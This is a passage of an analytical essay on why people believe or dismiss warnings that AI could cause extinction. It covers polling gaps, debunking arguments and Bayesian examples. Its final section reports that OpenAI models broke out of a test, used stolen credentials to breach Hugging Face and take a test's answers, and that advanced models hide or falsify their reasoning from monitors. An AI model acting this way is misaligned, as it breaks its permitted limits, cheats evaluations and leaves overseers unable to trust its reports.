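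SmarterArticles describes a different gap, in which someone reads that AI may kill everyone and then asks a chatbot to draft an email. In the October 2025 poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using one after reading such a warning is less contradictory than it seems, because one person giving up chatbots would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. It is harder to explain why someone would read the warning and not vote or campaign on the issue.

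Many people may not really believe what they tell pollsters, since they lose nothing by answering insincerely. The economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues tested whether followers of the preacher Harold Camping really believed his prophecy that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the researchers offered some of them $5 at once or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Members of another church were mostly willing to wait, but almost all of Camping's followers took the $5, which showed that they believed him.

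The same test would be much weaker for AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% is assuming a risk of about 1% a year, so they should want roughly $101 next year in place of $100 today. Ordinary impatience would hide a difference that small. Nobody seems to have tried anything similar with people who fear AI. But the large effect of wording suggests that people hold many of the answers only loosely.

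Trippenbach and colleagues favour another explanation, that people push away thoughts of their own death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and their own results fit it poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death too, yet they did better than messages about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't fit well either, since their participants took the danger more seriously after reading about it. In addition, 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings with about 2,200 people and failed.

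Helplessness is a more plausible effect. In Billet's survey, people who felt more in control tended to support drastic measures more, but experiments on other dangers give better evidence. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of frightening messages with more than 27,000 participants in total. The messages changed attitudes and behaviour on average, and worked better when they told people what they could do. Most of these studies were about health risks, which people can reduce by getting a vaccine or stopping smoking. Individuals have no equally effective protection against superintelligence.

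Even voting may seem pointless to people who worry about AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. No experiment seems to have tested whether adding a specific request to an extinction warning makes readers more likely to act.

The last explanation is low salience, meaning that people rarely have the issue in mind. Lakshya Jain of The Argument compares AI to abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans opposed overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but they didn't show how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The explanation nearly restates the gap, because saying that voters don't rank AI highly is one way of saying that it isn't salient. But it also predicts that a vivid event will move people who already hold the belief. The focus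 groups fit that prediction, though they weren't a controlled test.

The same gap exists for climate change. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, notes that more than half of young people in one survey said humanity was doomed, yet support for green parties in Europe had not surged. So the cause is probably not specific to AI. Among the general public, most of the gap may exist because people hold their answers loosely and don't think about the issue much. Helplessness probably matters more among people who have thought about the danger and are convinced.

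### Frightening or concrete messages?

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction or about harms people can already see. The evidence so far suggests that talking about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, which should reassure people who work on bias or jobs. It also suggests that jobs and children are better subjects for a petition aimed at the general public. But PauseAI could grow many times over by recruiting one person in a thousand, and a message that most people rank last might still be the best way to find those recruits.

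The choice also depends on what the campaign wants. In the first round of focus groups, people supported six policies, including safety tests and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for those policies can leave extinction out. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed to protect children and jobs will also help prevent a catastrophe, since safety tests and independent audits could serve both purposes. They admit that politicians might stop at something like age limits for chatbots. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants an international ban on superintelligence, because supporters who joined to protect children could be satisfied long before a ban is reached.

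A campaigner who talks only about jobs but thinks extinction is the main danger also risks losing people's trust when they find out. The approach Engagious recommends avoids this by starting with present problems, moving on to a real incident such as the Hugging Face attack, and only then raising the possibility of catastrophe.

ControlAI could test these approaches on its mailing list of more than 200,000 people. It could send each quarter of the list a different email, about extinction, jobs, the Hugging Face attack or all three, then count how many people in each group wrote to a politician. With 50,000 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference as small as 2% of people writing versus 2.4%. The test would at least measure action, but the subscribers already care about AI, so the most effective email might not work on strangers.

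## Whether the psychology of belief counts against the warnings

Some critics answer the warnings about AI by explaining why people believe them. They think the fear is religion in a new form, or an old habit of expecting disaster, or a sales pitch. Explanations like these are half of a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of what caused people to hold it. The whole argument goes like this:

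1. People believe X because of some cause, C.
2. C would have made them believe X whether or not X was true.
3. So their belief in X is unjustified.

Learning what caused a belief can be a good reason to doubt it. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, imagine a virus that makes everyone who catches it believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous. Someone who learns that she has the virus should stop trusting her fear of sunlight, because she would feel that fear even if sunlight were harmless.

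Both premises are hard to establish in real cases. Every belief has causes, so Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, requires a cause that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true, such as a coin toss, and that leaves no room for better causes. Kahane's example is a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the theory is right, the disease might only have drawn Marx's attention to the subject. He might then have found good reasons for what he wrote, and a critic would still have to read those reasons.

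Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Similarly, someone may fear AI because she read that an AI system broke out of a test and attacked a company. Reading this caused her fear, but it also gave her evidence. Morbid curiosity is a poor explanation of why people believe the warnings, because it mostly explains why they pay attention to them. A cascade is a better explanation, since people may believe a warning only because others seem to.

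### The likeness to religion

In a 2008 article called "Apocalyptic AI", which he later expanded into a book, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world with popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the righteous would live forever in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to upload their minds into machines and live forever in a virtual paradise. They believed that evolution, rather than God, guaranteed this outcome.

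Geraci wrote mainly about hope, so his comparison fits people who are eager for superintelligence much better than people who want to ban it.

In 2019 the anthropologist Beth Singler compared hope and despair. Her example of hope was a conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Her example of despair came from LessWrong, where in 2010 a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said it had psychologically harmed some readers. Other members compared Roko's AI to the God they had heard about in Sunday school, who punishes sin.

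Singler thinks anxiety about the present lay behind both moods. She treats them as moral commentary on the world as it is and doesn't try to settle whether either prediction is true. Roko's idea is also an odd example of what most of these communities fear, because the AI he imagined punishes people for failing to build it, whereas PauseAI wants nobody to build it.

Thelot (2026) goes further in *The AI Apocalypse* and draws a conclusion about policy. The essay describes six stages shared by many stories about the end of the world and matches each one to AI.

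| Stage | In religious stories | In stories about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | The world is corrupt | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| Prophecy | Somebody foretells a cataclysm | AI will free people from their bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine and disaster | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil fight a final battle | A misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone |
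| Intervention | God or a saviour steps in | A researcher solves the alignment problem |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom | Abundance and digital immortality |

Thelot concludes that policymakers can worry less about the warnings, which mostly reveal old, buried fears. That doesn't follow from the likeness, because a true story could have the same six stages. One of the essay's examples of an intervention is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to change its orbit.

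A debunker also has to show that the religious tradition caused the fear. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, about 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, though people can absorb a story from their culture without believing in God. The fear also extends beyond countries with a Christian tradition. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction.

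Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Apocalyptic stories have been popular for two thousand years, but widespread alarm about AI followed the release of ChatGPT and then the incidents of 2026. A tradition that hardly changed can't explain why the fear rose so quickly, though it may explain the form the fear takes, including why people find a story with a final battle so easy to follow.

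Some of the warnings' content also differs from religious beliefs about the end of the world. Many versions, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't promise that believers will be saved. People who expect an AI catastrophe also make predictions that others can test beforehand, such as how fast AI will improve at programming. And they try to prevent the catastrophe, while a Christian who looks forward to the Last Judgement has no reason to try to stop it.

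Religious warnings can also be conditional. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* points out that both kinds of prediction tend to include an "if": some people will be spared if they are faithful, or if engineers give AI human values. In the Book of Jonah, God spares Nineveh after its people repent. But conditional warnings are not specific to religion. Doctors tell patients they will live longer if they stop smoking. The people of Nineveh also had to satisfy a judge, while an engineer who tests whether a model will let people shut it down is looking for a fault that other engineers can test for too.

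### Bias and a century of false alarms

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, offers a psychological explanation for alarm about AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in the newsletter The Batch. He has seen people start with mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. He thinks some then keep going because of commitment and consistency bias, the pressure people feel to stay consistent with what they have already said.

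This is probably true of some people, but Ng doesn't estimate how many, and it fits some prominent cases badly. Evan Hubinger was giving much the same warning in 2022, when hardly anyone outside the field was listening, so public attention can't have been his reward, though praise from colleagues could have been. Commitment bias should also make forecasters cling to their published dates, but Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed theirs back during 2025, then brought them forward again in 2026. Their belief that AI is dangerous barely changed, which fits Ng's explanation better.

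Ng discusses the motives behind the warnings but doesn't use them to dismiss the warnings. He writes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight."

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilisation. Some intellectuals worried in the 1860s that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. Fear of technology destroying civilisation became widespread only after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air.

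Landau-Taylor thinks demand for such stories has been steady ever since, and that one technology after another has met it. Careful thinkers describe an extreme possibility, popularisers drop the caveats, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. The table lists seven of the fears he discusses, and its last column sorts them more strictly than he does.

| Fear | Widespread from | What happened | How the fear did |
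|---|---|---|---|
| War with modern weapons | 1918 | The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans | Wrong about the scale |
| Fallout from "cobalt bombs" | 1950 | Nobody built one | Untested |
| Famine from overpopulation | 1968 | Food became more plentiful | Wrong |
| Raw materials running out | 1972 | Metals and fuels became more plentiful | Wrong so far |
| A world poisoned by pollution | 1972 | Rich countries made industry clean up | Partly averted |
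| Nuclear winter | 1980s | There was no large nuclear war | Untested |
| An Earth too hot to live on | Late 1980s | The climate is still warming | Unsettled |

Only three of the seven are clear misses. The others are hard to score because, as with pollution, a warning that leads people to fix a problem can look like a false alarm afterwards.

Laplace's rule of succession can turn such a record into a probability. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next case at 1 in (*n* + 2). Seven false alarms give 1 in 9, or about 11%. The three clear misses give 20%. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, most of them religious, and 200 failures would give about 0.5%. The rule is very crude, partly because it assumes a 50% chance before there have been any cases, which is far too high for most doomsday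 predictions. But these results show how much the estimate depends on which past predictions are similar to the one about AI, and nobody can decide that without examining the argument about AI.

Defenders of the warnings also reply that survivors will always find that past warnings of extinction didn't come true, however dangerous the world is, because an extinction would leave nobody to record it. Suppose 1,000 planets each face ten dangers, and each danger has a 20% chance of killing everyone. About 107 planets survive all ten. If the chance is only 1% each time, about 904 survive. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would find ten warnings and no extinctions.

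This reply weakens the argument from false alarms but doesn't defeat it. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a large firing squad. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, someone who doesn't know how dangerous the world is should take humanity's survival as some evidence that the dangers were small, since survival is about eight times as likely in the safer case. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to a whole species.

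The reply also applies only to extinction. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and a famine of that size would have left plenty of survivors to record it. Failed predictions like this one are a good reason to distrust vivid forecasts that rest on simple models. They are weaker evidence about AI, because food supplies have no goals and don't resist control.

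Landau-Taylor reaches a similar view in his Palladium article. He thinks the technology of 2026 is not especially close to destroying civilisation, but he recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

### Is the fear a form of marketing?

The most common charge after Jacob Coxon's resignation was that fear helps sell AI. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public. He says technology companies present their products as the work of men so brilliant that the rest of us can't understand what they make, and that calling AI terribly dangerous makes these men seem even more brilliant. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic talk a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation.

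The science writer Adam Becker takes a slightly different view, Religion News Service reports. He thinks that even people who sincerely predict extinction help AI companies by making AI seem all-powerful. The article's best example is a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. Amazon evidently didn't expect this to put customers off. But the advertisement is joking about a fear, which is very different from sincerely claiming that the product may kill its buyers.

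Becker's charge is about the effects of the warnings, and he may well be right. Landau-Taylor thinks Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create the companies now building advanced AI. That would be a terrible result for Yudkowsky, but it can't debunk his belief, because he held it before those companies existed. To debunk the belief, a critic would have to show that people hold it because of the money.

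Some executives could be warning of danger to attract investment. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accuse Musk and Altman of doing this, while accepting that other people who sign public statements are sincere. An executive who is raising billions has an obvious reason to exaggerate what AI can do.

The explanation fits poorly with people who left jobs or risked money to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely, as Ball also reports. Coxon resigned two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. Yudkowsky was giving warnings in the early 2000s, when there was no such product to sell.

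Campaigners who call for a halt, such as PauseAI, are even harder to explain as salespeople. The industry's political spending is also evidence against the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch, since much of it supports candidates who favour light regulation. If executives thought fear of extinction was good for business, they would have little reason to blame "doomers" for turning the public against AI.

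Ng describes a subtler motive. Large companies may encourage fear so that governments impose rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This is more plausible, since established companies in many industries have benefited from complicated rules. But in 2026 the largest AI companies themselves suffered from government restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that the US government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This shows that frightening a government is a risky way to win favourable rules, but it doesn't clear the companies of the motive, since they may have hoped for a better result.

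People can also benefit from giving a warning without being paid for it. Coxon became famous, and safety researchers need others to think their subject matters. A person who gives up a fortune probably isn't motivated by money, but could still want admiration or be mistaken.

### What is left after a belief is debunked

Even if one of these explanations succeeded completely, it would not follow that AI is safe, and a worked example shows why.

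Suppose people are building advanced AI in 1,000 worlds, and it threatens human survival in 100 of them. A woman who doesn't know which kind she lives in should start with a 10% estimate that her world is under threat. She then learns that many intelligent people in her world fear extinction. How much she should change her estimate depends on how often such a fear would spread in worlds where AI is a threat and in worlds where it isn't.

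| Fear spreads if the danger is real | Fear spreads if it isn't | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 6% of the time | 53% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |

In the second row, fear spreads in 60 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 270 of the 900 safe ones. Her world is one of those 330, so the chance that it is dangerous is 60 ÷ 330, or about 18%. In the last row, fear spreads equally often whether or not the danger is real, so the chance is 60 ÷ 600, the same 10% she started with.

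A successful debunking moves her to the last row. It removes a reason to believe in the danger without giving her a reason to disbelieve in it, and Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" in this sense. Her estimate would fall below 10% only if people were *less* likely to be afraid when the danger is real than when it isn't, and none of the three explanations implies that.

The debunking still matters if she had been relying on other people's fear. If she had moved from 10% to 53% because so many experts were worried, she would have to go back to 10%. And if the 10% itself came from hearing Hubinger's estimate, she would have to go back to whatever she thought before that.

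Kahane thinks debunking is most powerful when a belief rests on intuition alone, because the belief then has no other support. Many p(doom) figures rest partly on intuition. Landau-Taylor complains that under the elaborate calculations, a group of experts "just kind of feel a vibe" that the catastrophe is coming soon. He is too harsh on forecasters who publish their models, but the complaint is fair when someone gives a number and no reasons. The complaint doesn't apply to the argument that a capable system with the wrong goals would resist being shut down, because a critic can examine each step of that argument and say which one is wrong.

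### Disbelief has causes too

A defender of the warnings can use the same argument against the critics. People may dismiss the danger because of wishful thinking, because they expect life to go on as normal, or because they have invested in AI. All three would encourage disbelief whether or not AI was dangerous.

There is good evidence for each of these tendencies in other settings. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that American students generally thought bad events, such as divorce or a heart attack, were less likely to happen to them than to their classmates. Normality bias is the tendency to treat a disaster as an ordinary day. After the first plane hit the World Trade Center in 2001, many people in the towers made phone calls, gathered their things or shut down their computers before they left.

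An experiment from the 1990s shows how quickly a personal stake can affect judgement. The economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both could earn a small bonus by accurately predicting what a real judge had awarded. Those who played the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more, on average, than those who played the driver.

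Many prominent sceptics have much larger stakes than that. David Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. This doesn't mean either of them is wrong. But if their interests would have made them sceptical whether or not the danger was real, their scepticism is little evidence about it, and we have to judge their arguments instead.

Dismissing an opponent as biased is harder than it looks. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, discusses a man at a school music contest who thinks a boy called Aksel played best, and who turns out to be Aksel's father. Another listener would naturally discount his opinion. But if the father is also a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism, the listener can't be sure that he is biased. Similarly, an Anthropic researcher may own shares and have frightened friends, but she has also seen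 models that outsiders haven't. Ng has investments, but also decades of experience in building AI.

Ballantyne adds that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves. They judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. He compares this to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs her reasoning, but she doesn't notice, so she needs an instrument to check whether she can trust her reasoning.

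Plunkett and colleagues found that people also judge debunking explanations by whose belief is under attack. They told 539 American adults about an imaginary discovery that explained either belief in God or atheism through brain activity. Some read that the activity was normal, and others that it was abnormal, such as small seizures. Atheists were more sceptical of the abnormal-brain explanation when it was about atheism, and of the normal-brain explanation when it was about belief in God. Religious participants showed no clear difference. If people treat explanations of AI fear the same way, a critic will find "it's just anxiety" more convincing than a worried researcher will, whatever the evidence for it.

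Even long discussion may not remove the problem. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to debate for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither estimate had changed much. At least one group must have been badly wrong, but nobody could tell which from how sincere the members were.

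### Evidence that needs judging on its merits

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter about slowing AI development. They wrote that the companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. By early August, 1,324 people had signed the letter, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

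It's easy to read too much into the letter. It doesn't mention extinction or require any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one. They therefore gave up very little by signing. The signers also read the same research and often know one another, so their signatures don't represent 1,324 independent opinions.

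Critics quickly attacked the signers' motives. The AI Daily Brief lists accusations of regulatory capture (using rules to protect the companies that helped write them) and virtue signalling, along with the objection that the industry could stop by itself. The signers answer that objection by saying that any company or country that slows down alone will fall behind. The accusations about motive may be partly true, because a slowdown for everyone could help the companies already in the lead. But they don't show whether AI research is close to being automated. Outsiders can investigate that directly, as METR did in November when it estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

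The attack on Hugging Face, which came shortly before the letter, is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on opinion. Nolan reports that two OpenAI models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they took the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

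Explanations of why people fear AI don't change the fact that this event happened, though its implications are still open to argument. It shows that a model can break rules to reach a goal, and that its developer may not be the first to notice. But the models were trying to cheat on a test, and someone could accept the whole account and still doubt that a future system would kill anyone.

Employees' fears made news again in November 2026. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new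 models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

Ng's explanation fits these sources poorly, because anonymous people get no public attention or praise. It is also unclear how they would profit from telling a reporter that their employer's best products may be unsellable. A shared mood inside the companies could still have influenced them. "Many" is also vague, and two dozen sources can't establish what most of the staff think, especially if the frightened ones were more willing to talk.

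The companies didn't deny the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Statements like these are also good public relations, so the reported test results deserve more weight than either the employees' fear or the companies' reassurance.

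The most important of those results concerns the reasoning that models write out before they act, which researchers read to catch dangerous plans. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a model that passes a safety test may not be safe, and the companies' evidence of safety is weaker than it looks. Outside researchers with access to the models and the test records could check this without knowing why anyone at the companies is afraid.
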